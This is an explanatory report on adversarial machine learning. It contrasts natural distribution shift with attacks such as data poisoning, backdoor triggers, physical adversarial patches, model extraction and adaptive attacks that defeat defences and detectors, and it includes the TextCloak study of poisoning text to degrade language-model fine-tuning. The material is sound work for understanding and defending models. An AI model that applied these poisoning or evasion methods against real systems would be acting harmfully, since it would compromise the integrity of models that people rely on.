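# Data poisoning, physical adversarial patches and model extraction: how attacks on AI differ from natural distribution shift

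## Background: learned models, shifting data and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may corrupt the examples from which a system learns, place a misleading printed pattern in front of its camera, or build a copy of the system from its answers. These systems also fail when nobody is attacking them, because the data they receive in use differs from their training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Snow on a road sign can produce the same wrong output as a malicious sticker, though in a very different way.

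### How a model learns

A road-sign recogniser in a car takes a camera image and returns the type of sign in it, such as stop, give way or a speed limit of 50. It is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and it learns to tell signs apart from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The developer collects photographs of signs, pays people to attach the correct name, or label, to each one, and runs a training algorithm on the labelled photographs. The classifier's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and an image model often has many millions of them. For each photograph, the classifier outputs a probability for every type of sign. A loss function expresses the gap between those probabilities and the label as a single number, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of photographs to lower that number.

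The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In a small worked example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a model gives the correct labels of two inputs probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The losses are about 2.30 and 0.69, with an average of 1.50. Had the model given both correct labels a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. If f is the model, l the loss, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) the n training images with their labels, training looks for parameters that make the following average small:

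(1/n) · [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It stands in for the expected loss over every image the recogniser might receive, which nobody can compute. The training examples are drawn from the training distribution, written P_train(X, Y), which describes how often each image X occurs with each label Y. Using the average in this way assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution, in which case a large enough training sample fairly represents them.

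A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the parameters have stored those examples, so developers hold some data back. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual division into three parts. The training set is used to fit the parameters. The validation set lets developers monitor progress and notice when the model is fitting the training set too closely. The test set is used only at the end, to measure performance on examples the model has never received. Fashion-MNIST, a standard practice dataset of clothing pictures in ten categories, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. Castro and his co-authors warn that developers who reuse the same test set through many rounds of improvement end up fitting their choices to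 it, which makes the reported score a less reliable estimate of performance on new data.

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns in much the same way. Its developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The label is the token that actually came next, so this stage, called pretraining, needs no human annotators. The loss is again cross-entropy, and held-out text serves as the test set. Developers then train the model on much smaller collections of example replies, and commonly with reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm makes a reply more probable if human raters or automatic checks score it well. The training distribution is then a mixture of web pages, books, computer code and specially written conversations. Much of this data comes from people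 the developer has never met. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists internet data used for training among the things an attacker can manipulate.

### What a test score leaves out

The test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so by itself a score of 99% is evidence only of how the model will perform on more data from that collection.

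The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes, from its authors' own experience, a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but few from healthy men, who are harder to recruit, so it asked university students to give blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, and it would have done as well on held-out samples from the same groups. But the students differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and alcohol consumption, and any of these differences would have been enough to separate the groups without helping a doctor tell a sick older man from a healthy one. The chapter also describes a roadside detector that did well on test images from a video-game engine but disastrously in a real car, because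 it had come to rely on the one simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

Even in principle, good test accuracy guarantees nothing about data from elsewhere. Suppose that after training, the pictures stay the same but people swap the labels "cat" and "dog". A classifier that was always right would now always be wrong, and inspecting the new pictures could not reveal the change. No learning method can be reliable on new data without some assumption about how that data relates to the old. In practice, something usually stays the same, and the standard classification of shifts is based on what that is.

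The failure may also be hard to notice after deployment. Images in use generally lack the labels that test images have, so a hospital or a car maker may have no direct way to compute the model's accuracy on them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use that arises without anyone targeting the model. The difference can be written as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y). Some papers, including *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), define the term by this inequality alone, whatever its cause, but this report uses the narrower sense. The joint distribution can be factored as either P(X) · P(Y|X), the inputs and then the label given the input, or P(Y) · P(X|Y), the labels and then the input given the label. Each of the three usual kinds of shift is a change in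 one of these factors.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of input to label, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In medicine, the standard example is a hospital's new X-ray machine. The patients and their illnesses are the same as before, but the new machine converts radiation into grey levels differently, so the images have a different contrast and texture.

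*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a classifier's performance can fall when the hospital and X-ray machine change. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise COVID-19 on 300 chest X-rays from a Fujifilm machine in one Spanish hospital, then tested it on sets of 94 images from that hospital and a second one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). In the second hospital, the AUC fell by 9.8 points on the same model of machine, by 18.9 on a Carestream machine, and by 33.5 on a General Electric machine, where the classifier did no better than chance. When the researchers grouped the images by the features the network had computed, the groups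 matched the three makes of machine and did not separate sick from healthy. They attribute the collapse to the detector's response function, the rule that converts radiation dose into pixel value, which was linear in the General Electric machine and logarithmic in the other two. They may well be right, but the samples were small and the study had only one linear machine, so other peculiarities of that machine could have contributed.

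*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports the same general pattern. Changing the scanner reduced performance in eleven of fourteen combinations of dataset, task and pair of scanning sites, and the size of the drop depended on the type of imaging.

The damage can also take a form that a single headline measure does not show. A screening program uses a threshold to turn the model's continuous score into a decision, and patients who score above it come back for more tests. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast-cancer model's threshold on one manufacturer's mammograms, then applied the model to mammograms from others. The model still ranked the cases well, but its scores as a whole had shifted, so the old threshold was in the wrong place.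 On one unfamiliar scanner, Youden's index (the share of cancers caught plus the share of healthy cases cleared, minus one) was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after the researchers realigned the scores with the original distribution, which required no diagnoses from the new site.

A label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes, P(Y), while each class looks the same as before, so that P(X|Y) is constant. The usual medical example is a disease that is more common in one region than in another. The effect can be large. Suppose a model that reads X-rays flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a test set where half the patients were sick, 90% of its alarms were correct. A clinic then uses the model on 1,000 people, of whom ten are sick, and the X-rays of each group look as they did in the test set. The model flags nine of the ten sick people and 99 of the 990 healthy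 ones, so only nine of its 108 alarms, about 8%, are correct.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(Y|X). If a new guideline lowers the size at which a spot on the lung counts as suspicious, the same scan can need a different label than it did last year. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most severe kind of shift, because the rule the model learned is out of date.

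Other classifications are finer. Abdelsamea and his co-authors add a conditional shift, in which P(X|Y) changes because a disease looks different in another population or on another device. Castro's group has separate names for changes in patients' anatomy and changes in imaging equipment. Real cases tend to combine several kinds of shift. Their example is a model for outlining brain tumours, developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used in ordinary clinics whose scanners have weaker magnets. The clinical scans have lower resolution, the patients are younger, and the mix of tumour types is different.

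Each kind of shift calls for a different remedy. For a covariate shift, a developer can retrain with each training example weighted by P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that images common in use but rare in training count for more. This method fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data, because their weight would have to be infinite. Reweighting a training set of summer photographs, for example, cannot add pictures of snow. For a label shift, the weights are P_use(y)/P_train(y), which a developer can estimate from the model's predictions on unlabelled data and a record of how often it confuses one class with another. Concept shift has no comparable shortcut, so someone has to label new examples.

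Applying the wrong remedy can make matters worse, and it is not always obvious which kind of shift has occurred. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared statistical alarms based on the distribution of a model's outputs with alarms based on features of the images. The output alarm was better at detecting changes in how common a disease was. With 250 mammography exams, however, it detected only 25% of changes in scanner, while almost every version of the image alarm detected at least 80%.

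### What an attacker wants, can do and knows

None of these formulas includes an attacker. Security researchers describe one with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's stored parameters.

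Attackers differ in how specific their goals are. An attacker may want any error, such as a stop sign classified as anything else, or a particular error, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. Sometimes an attacker wants errors in only one direction. For example, a malware author wants a virus scanner to classify the malware as harmless, but gains nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program as malicious.

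An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can control or access. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use and source code, together with the ability to send queries and read the answers. They also record whether an attacker who adds training examples can choose their labels. A threat model normally also limits how the attacker can use these capabilities. Much of the research on images permits only small changes, requiring the original image x and the altered image x′ to satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between two images and ε is a small number. With one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. An adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern optimised to make a vision model err, may change pixels by any amount, but only inside one region of the scene.

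Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see its internals, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can see at most its answers, which may be full lists of probabilities or only the top class, and may be limited in number. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, the network's design but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. White-box analysis is used to find out how bad things could get. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but the converse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. An adaptive attack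 is one designed with knowledge of the particular model or defence it is meant to defeat.

A threat model describes a possible attacker but doesn't show that one exists. Carlini and colleagues say that road signs are a favourite example in the literature, but that real attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars crash.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Computer security traditionally sorts harms by which of three properties they damage: integrity, availability or confidentiality. The same properties apply to learned models. Integrity means that the system does what it is supposed to do. An attacker violates it by making the recogniser report a speed limit where there is a stop sign. Availability means that legitimate users can get timely and reliable service. An attacker can reduce it by flooding a model with queries that are unusually slow to process,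 or by corrupting the training data so broadly that the model is useless for everyone. Confidentiality means that restricted information stays restricted, which for a learned model covers its training data, parameters and design. Vassilev and colleagues classify harms to confidentiality under "privacy", as most of the machine-learning literature does, but note that traditional security prefers "confidentiality".

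### From data to deployed model

Developers build a recogniser by collecting photographs and training a model on them. On the road, the finished model receives images and returns answers. Things can go wrong at each of these stages and in the model itself.

Snow hides parts of road signs and whitens their surroundings, so a recogniser trained on summer photographs receives inputs unlike any in its training data and makes more mistakes. This change in the inputs is a covariate shift. Poisoned training images, such as stop signs with a small yellow square that are labelled "speed limit", can produce a recogniser that is accurate on ordinary signs but wrong whenever the yellow square appears. A sticker with a carefully computed pattern, placed on a real stop sign, can make an unpoisoned, fully trained recogniser report a speed limit. A competitor can submit thousands of sign photographs to a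 recogniser, record its answers and use them to train a rival, without changing the original.

Data poisoning therefore happens before or during training. The attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The yellow square is an example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The attacker needs some control over the training data but may never see the model. To use a backdoor, somebody must also put the trigger in front of the camera. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control during both training and deployment. Backdoors damage a model's integrity, while cruder forms of poisoning can damage its availability.

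The sticker attack happens during deployment. It is an example of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model makes a mistake, and it again threatens integrity. The attacker needs access to a physical surface and a way to work out which pattern will succeed, which is much easier if they can see the model's internals.

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's outputs to build a copy of it or recover some of its parameters. This requires only the query access of an ordinary customer. Extraction breaches the model's confidentiality and can lead to other attacks, because the attacker can use the copy as a surrogate model, inspecting it freely while designing an adversarial patch to use against the original.

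## What makes a manipulation adversarial rather than a shift

A malicious sticker on a road sign is adversarial because its maker searched for a pattern that the sign recogniser gets wrong, whereas snow falls without regard to the recogniser. Snow can lead to the same wrong answer and may cover far more of the sign, so a developer cannot distinguish the two by the answer alone or by the size of the change. Because the sticker results from a search for errors, the developer needs a different measure of error for it than for snow.

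### Average error and worst-case error

Take a model f and one new distribution P_use, such as the road signs of a snowy winter. The expected error under this shift is the average loss over images from that distribution:

R_shift(f) = E [ l(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_use

Now suppose that an attacker may replace each image x with any image x′ within a distance ε of it. The expected error becomes

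R_attack(f) = E [ max l(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn from P

The loss is still averaged over the signs the car meets, because this attacker controls only how each sign is altered, not which sign comes next. For each sign, the attacker always picks the permitted change that produces the highest loss.

The extra "max" makes the second quantity much harder to measure. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average error. Measuring worst-case error requires finding the most damaging change to every image, which is usually too hard to do exactly. Researchers therefore run an attack algorithm and count its successes. A weak algorithm misses errors that a better one would find, which makes the model look safer than it is.

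An attacker's success rate can be far higher than the recogniser's average error rate. Suppose each sign has k variants, each with a different sticker, and the recogniser misreads each variant with probability 1%, independently of the others. Someone who picks a variant at random causes an error 1% of the time, whatever k is. An attacker who can choose the variant succeeds whenever the recogniser misreads at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^k. That is 9.6% for k = 10, 63% for k = 100 and 99.3% for k = 500.

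These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, but a sign that is hard to read with one sticker is probably hard to read with another. If the recogniser failed on every variant of 1% of the signs and on no variant of the rest, the attacker's success rate would stay at 1% however large k was. But if each sign had 100 variants and the recogniser failed on exactly one of them, the attacker would always succeed. The average error is 1% in both cases, so a test that samples variants at random and reports only the average cannot distinguish them.

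Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. They give this as a reason to attack one's own model even if a real attacker is unlikely.

### The order of moves

The usual case for treating attacks separately from shifts can be set out as a short argument:

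1. A natural shift does not depend on the model. Snow falls on road signs in the same way whichever recogniser a car uses.
2. An attacker chooses an input after learning something about the model or its defence.
3. A fixed test set contains only inputs that somebody chose beforehand.
4. So a good score on a fixed test set puts no upper limit on the error that an attacker can cause.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the order of moves explicit by describing attack and defence as a game. Suppose a vandal paints the same stripe on every stop sign in a city without considering how any recogniser works. This creates a new distribution of stop signs. The defender can photograph these signs, label them and train on them, just as for snow. The same is true of any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model, however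 elaborate, because its inputs come from a distribution the defender can sample.

This remedy fails if the procedure takes the model's parameters as an input, because retraining changes the parameters. The procedure then produces different images, so the defender has no stable distribution to learn from. Gilmer and colleagues therefore separate reactive defences, which respond to attacks already in circulation, from proactive ones, which must withstand attacks that nobody has yet made. They suggest that confusing the two caused some of the field's disputes. Several published detectors of manipulated images could have worked against an attacker who had to choose an attack before seeing the detector, but failed once the attacker could study it.

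The outcome also depends on what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of constraint:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with changes that no person can detect | They found no convincing case |
| Content-preserving change | A given input with visible changes, as long as its content survives | A pirate stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
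| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content or function | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief's attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

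The formula for R_attack, with its small distance ε, best matches the first row, the only one without a convincing example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences used rules of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time. Nobody had broken it under its own rule, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. When they let the attacker alter the background freely while leaving the digit readable, its accuracy fell to zero. They also tried redrawing a single line across the image at random angles until the classifier made a mistake, which took a median of six attempts. This attacker needed no access to the model's internals, only the freedom to keep trying and use whichever variant worked.

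Carlini and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the paper by Gilmer's group, agree that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats. They still defend testing against such changes, arguing that a model that cannot withstand them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. That is a good reason to reject models that fail the test, but it gives no assurance about those that pass, as the digit classifier showed.

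### Exceptions to the argument

Some natural shifts depend on the model. If a navigation app predicts that a side street will be fast and sends thousands of drivers down it, the street becomes slow. A bank whose model refuses loans to certain applicants never learns whether they would have repaid, so the model's own decisions change its next training set. Nobody is trying to make either model fail. But a test set collected before the app launched would miss the congestion, so fixed tests can be misleading even without an attacker.

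The drivers want to get home, and the forecast error is a by-product whose size depends on the traffic. An attacker, by contrast, compares possible inputs by the error they cause and uses the one that causes the most. The first premise is therefore too strong, and a better version is that nobody selects a natural shift for the errors it produces.

The second premise has exceptions too, since many attackers have no access to the model they target. Someone making an adversarial patch to fool a car maker's recogniser may optimise it on a surrogate model instead. This can work because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, an image that fools one model often fools another, even one with a different design and different training data. Once printed, the patch is as fixed as the vandal's stripe, and a defender who obtains it can photograph it and train on the pictures. But the patch came from a search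 for errors that the two models probably share, so it is likely to do more damage than a random pattern of the same size. The attacker can also run the search again and print a new patch.

A data poisoner moves even earlier, before the target model exists. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this order of moves in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. In the strongest version they review, an adversary inspects a clean sample of n data points and replaces a fraction ε of them with anything. The statistician moves last, deciding how to use the corrupted sample after receiving it. This is an advantage because the adversary has to anticipate that decision.

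In estimating an average, for example, an adversary who corrupts a single value can shift the mean as far as they like but can hardly move the median. A statistician who suspects corruption can therefore use the median, or remove points that look out of place. But the same corrupted sample may be consistent with two different populations. No method can then identify the true one, and the resulting error does not vanish as the sample grows. A developer who trains a model by a standard published recipe also loses much of the advantage of acting after the poisoner, because the poisoner can predict the recipe and test attacks against it in advance.

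Attackers can study the finished model, practise on a surrogate, or predict how the developer will train it. In each case, they choose inputs or data according to how they expect the model to respond.

### Treating an attack as the worst possible shift

One branch of statistics handles shifts and some attacks with the same formula. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, trains a model to do as well as possible under the worst distribution in a chosen set:

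min over f of [ max over Q in B of E_Q [ l(f(x), y) ] ]

The set B, called the uncertainty set, usually contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. Blanchet and colleagues count malicious manipulation after deployment as one cause of distributional shift, alongside the ordinary transfer of a model to a slightly different dataset. The formula applies whether or not anyone caused the shift deliberately.

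Developers can train a model for the worst case even when there is no attacker. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which nearly all the waterbirds have water behind them. The classifier may learn to recognise the background, and then misclassify a waterbird standing on land. Group DRO divides the training images into groups, here by bird and background, and minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group, so that the rare waterbirds on land count for as much as the common ones on water.

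Evasion fits the framework exactly if B is chosen to match the threat model. Let B contain every distribution that results from moving each input by no more than ε. In the worst of these distributions, each input has moved to its own most damaging position, so the maximum over B equals R_attack.

Other choices of B give a worse match. One common family of uncertainty sets changes only the weight each existing example receives. This suits a hospital whose mix of patients may change, but it cannot represent a sticker that appears in none of the training photographs. Another family uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It allows inputs absent from the training data. Its most common form limits only the average distance moved, so the imagined attacker could leave most images alone and change a few drastically. Choosing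 B therefore amounts to writing a threat model. If the set is too small, it leaves out real attacks, and if it is too large, the developer sacrifices ordinary accuracy to guard against distributions that will never occur.

Poisoning needs a different treatment, because the training data at the centre of B are corrupt. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that some versions of DRO give extra weight to extreme data points, which could increase the influence of a poisoned example. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) likewise describes manipulation before training and manipulation of a finished model's inputs as separate games. Li and colleagues combine the two in a set-up where an adversary first replaces a fraction ε of the training data and the distribution in use then shifts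 away from the clean one. Their algorithm's error, relative to the best achievable worst-case loss, is at most proportional to √ε, so cutting the corrupted share to a quarter would halve the bound. The proof covers a class of linear models and does not extend to deep neural networks.

Neither R_shift nor R_attack captures the harm of model extraction, because both measure only the victim model's mistakes. The photographs that a competitor submits to copy a road-sign recogniser may differ from the ones a car would take, so there may well be a covariate shift in the queries. The harm, however, is what the competitor gains. The recogniser can answer every query correctly while its owner loses a trade secret, and correct answers are generally more useful to the copier than wrong ones. Li and colleagues do mention defence against extraction among the applications of DRO, so its mathematics can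 still help a defender.

Describing an attack as a worst-case shift thus works well for evasion, but it covers poisoning only with an additional model of corrupted training data and does not cover extraction.

### Four hard cases

In a typical attack, someone intends to cause an error, searches for an input that causes it, and adapts when the defender responds. These elements do not always occur together.

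ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 natural photographs that researchers selected because classifiers got them wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered new pictures from public websites for 200 of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test. They ran the pictures through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and discarded every picture that either version classified correctly on any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This filter reduced 81,413 pictures of dragonflies to 8,925. The researchers then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452 dragonflies, and picked out 80 clear pictures by hand.

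A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% of these pictures correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Other models not used in the filtering also did badly, so the pictures exposed weaknesses that the models shared. The pictures were unaltered, and the photographers had no interest in classifiers. Searching through natural images was enough to turn a modest error rate into near-total failure, much as in the calculation with k variants.

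A real attacker can run the same search. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes for a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each had some errors on its test set, and many of the defences had raised that error rate.

ImageNet-A is a fixed set that has not adapted as classifiers have improved. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists five image models with scores between 69.3% and 87.3%. Those scores show real progress on difficult photographs, but not that the newer models would withstand the same filtering procedure, since anyone could repeat it against one of them and keep the pictures it gets wrong.

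Intent can turn a natural shift into an attack. Gilmer and colleagues note that many shops sell shirts printed with road signs and that self-driving cars have to cope with pedestrians who wear them. The designer wanted to sell clothes, and the wearer probably likes the joke. For the car maker, such shirts are a natural shift, which more training images might well fix. If someone wears the same shirt beside a motorway to make cars brake, it becomes an attack, even though the camera receives the same kind of image and the same extra training would help. The attack involves no optimisation, and neither would deliberately knocking over a stop sign.

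Intent still matters to the car maker because it affects how often a given image occurs and what happens next, neither of which the image shows. Ordinary wearers of the shirt turn up at random, and few of them will be walking beside a motorway. An attacker can choose the most dangerous place and time, and can try something else if the shirt stops working.

Spam is hard to filter mainly because spammers adapt. To the owner of a filter, a change in the wording of spam may look like any other drift in the data. Gilmer and colleagues recall that spammers once avoided detection by misspelling the words that filters associated with spam, and that researchers responded with a filter that could handle such misspellings. This defence was sensible because the trick was common at the time, even though it could not stop every possible message. Until the spammers changed tactics, the misspelled messages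 formed a distribution on which the defender could train. But the spammers wanted their advertisements delivered, so each success by the filter gave them a reason to change the messages again. A spammer can do this without understanding the filter or running any optimisation, by sending several versions and reusing the one that gets through.

The last case is defensive poisoning, in which owners of text may alter it before publication so that a language model trained on it without permission learns badly. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do the rewriting. The model produces several versions of a batch of text, and the researchers fine-tune a surrogate model on each version and measure the surrogate's error on clean examples. Rewrites that cause more error earn a higher reward, with penalties if the meaning changes too much or the prose becomes unnatural.

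The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on the altered texts. It averaged 51.7% over six sets of test questions, compared with 69.4% after training on the originals and 58.3% with no fine-tuning. The 17.7-point drop between the original and altered texts was very uneven. Scores fell by 54.2 points on one set of reasoning questions but only 4.0 on mathematics. This test favours the rewrites, because Qwen3-8B was also the surrogate used to develop them. The effect varied widely on models not used in development. Phi-4 lost 45.8 points on the reasoning questions, while Mistral-7B lost only 1.3 on reading comprehension.

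In this scenario, the owner publishes once and cannot respond afterwards, so Zhao and colleagues let the trainer adapt by paraphrasing the text, using training methods meant to resist manipulation, or adding clean data from elsewhere. Some of these measures weakened the protection, but it remained effective. When only 20% of the training examples were protected and the rest came from a similar public dataset, the score on the reasoning questions still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%.

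An owner who uses a surrogate model to alter text so that it disrupts training is technically poisoning data. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the owner the defender and the person training the model the attacker, because the owner has not consented to the training. The optimisation would be the same if a vandal poisoned a public dataset. Whether the alteration counts as an attack or as protection depends on who has a right to use the text, which cannot be determined by measuring the model.

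### Fixed benchmarks and adaptive attacks

For a developer deciding how to test a model, whether someone is searching for errors and adapting their attempts matters more than their motive. If nobody is searching for errors, a fixed benchmark works well. Researchers can collect photographs from new hospitals or snowy roads once, label them, and compare many models on the same images. The score estimates performance under that shift, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

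Early research on defences for image classifiers relied on similar tests. In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. The fast gradient sign method followed in 2014. For each pixel, it calculates whether a slightly brighter or darker value would increase the loss, then moves the pixel a small fixed amount in that direction. Its inventors wanted to demonstrate a property of neural networks, not to provide a strong test of security. But it was quick and easy to run, and many defences achieved near-perfect results against it.

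Some of these defences had only hidden the information that the attack used, which researchers call gradient masking. The gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, no longer pointed towards an image that would fool the model, although such images still existed close to the original. An attacker who knew this could estimate useful gradients by querying the model, optimise a different loss function, or prepare the image on an undefended surrogate model and then use it against the defended one.

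In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such adaptive attacks to break many methods for detecting manipulated images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the two had shown by 2018 that 18 defences were weaker than first reported, with Anish Athalye as co-author on one of the papers. Rebuilding one set of defences from a leading conference took five times as long as evaluating their security.

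Carlini and colleagues concluded that every defence should be tested against adaptive attacks. Running existing attacks with their default settings proves little, since their designers tuned them against older defences. The evaluator should ask why the defence might stop a known attack and then change the attack accordingly. If an attacker who can see the model's internals does worse than one who cannot, or if allowing larger changes makes an attack less successful, the attack is probably faulty, because an attacker with more power can always imitate one with less. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion".

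An attack counts as breaking a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated limits. Altering the background therefore did not break the digit classifier, because its robustness claim did not cover such changes, but it did show that the claim was of little practical use.

Even a careful adaptive evaluation cannot prove that a model is safe, because someone may later find a better attack. A certified defence provides a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. Carlini and colleagues explain that such proofs generally apply only to the specific examples checked, not to the next image the model receives. When they wrote their guide in 2019, the best uncertified defences also appeared to withstand far larger changes than any proof could cover.

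A developer who has both an ordinary error rate and an error rate under attack still has to weigh one against the other. If a fraction a of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error is

(1 − a) · (ordinary error) + a · (error under attack)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers that takes into account how often attackers are present. One defended model was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended model was never the best choice, however often attackers were present, even though it was more robust than the undefended model. The 7.1% threshold came from an attack with ten optimisation steps, and a stronger attack would change it.

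The researchers disagreed about how well ordinary test error indicates a model's security. Most held that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of them, replied that the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method supports his point, since the images it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet most undefended classifiers misclassify them.

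## Whether robustness to natural shift and to attack go together

Robustness to attack and robustness to natural shift go together for some kinds of shift. For many others researchers have found no link, and sometimes protecting a model against attack makes it worse at coping with natural change. A link would be useful to a car maker that trains its sign recogniser to withstand malicious stickers, for example, if the same training also helped in snow. One method could then deal with both problems, and a cheap test on snowy photographs could partly replace an expensive test against attackers.

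### Adversarial training

Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on attacked images. Because an attacker can compute new images for a retrained model, the algorithm keeps attacking the current version throughout training. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. It uses the gradient to move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
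2. If the altered image is now further than ε from the original, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted one.
3. It repeats these two steps several times.
4. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

The training therefore aims at the worst-case error R_attack, although the search in the first three steps finds only an approximate worst case.

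*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective defence against small changes to an image, but one with two persistent drawbacks. The model usually becomes less accurate on unaltered images. Its protection also depends on how the developer measured the size of a change during training. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under an ℓ₂ limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A model trained under one limit is often much weaker against attacks that obey the other.

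### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of failure are essentially one problem. Their argument starts with random noise. Take a photograph and change each of its numbers by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose that a classifier gets a fraction μ of these noisy copies wrong. If the classifier is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates its classes, the distance d from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

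d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 0.01 it is about −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives a distance of about 0.23.

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of 0.1 · √3072, or about 5.54. If a linear classifier misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred, the nearest misclassified point is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. An attacker can make do with this much smaller change by moving the picture straight towards the boundary, whereas random noise spreads its movement over 3,072 directions, nearly all of which are harmless.

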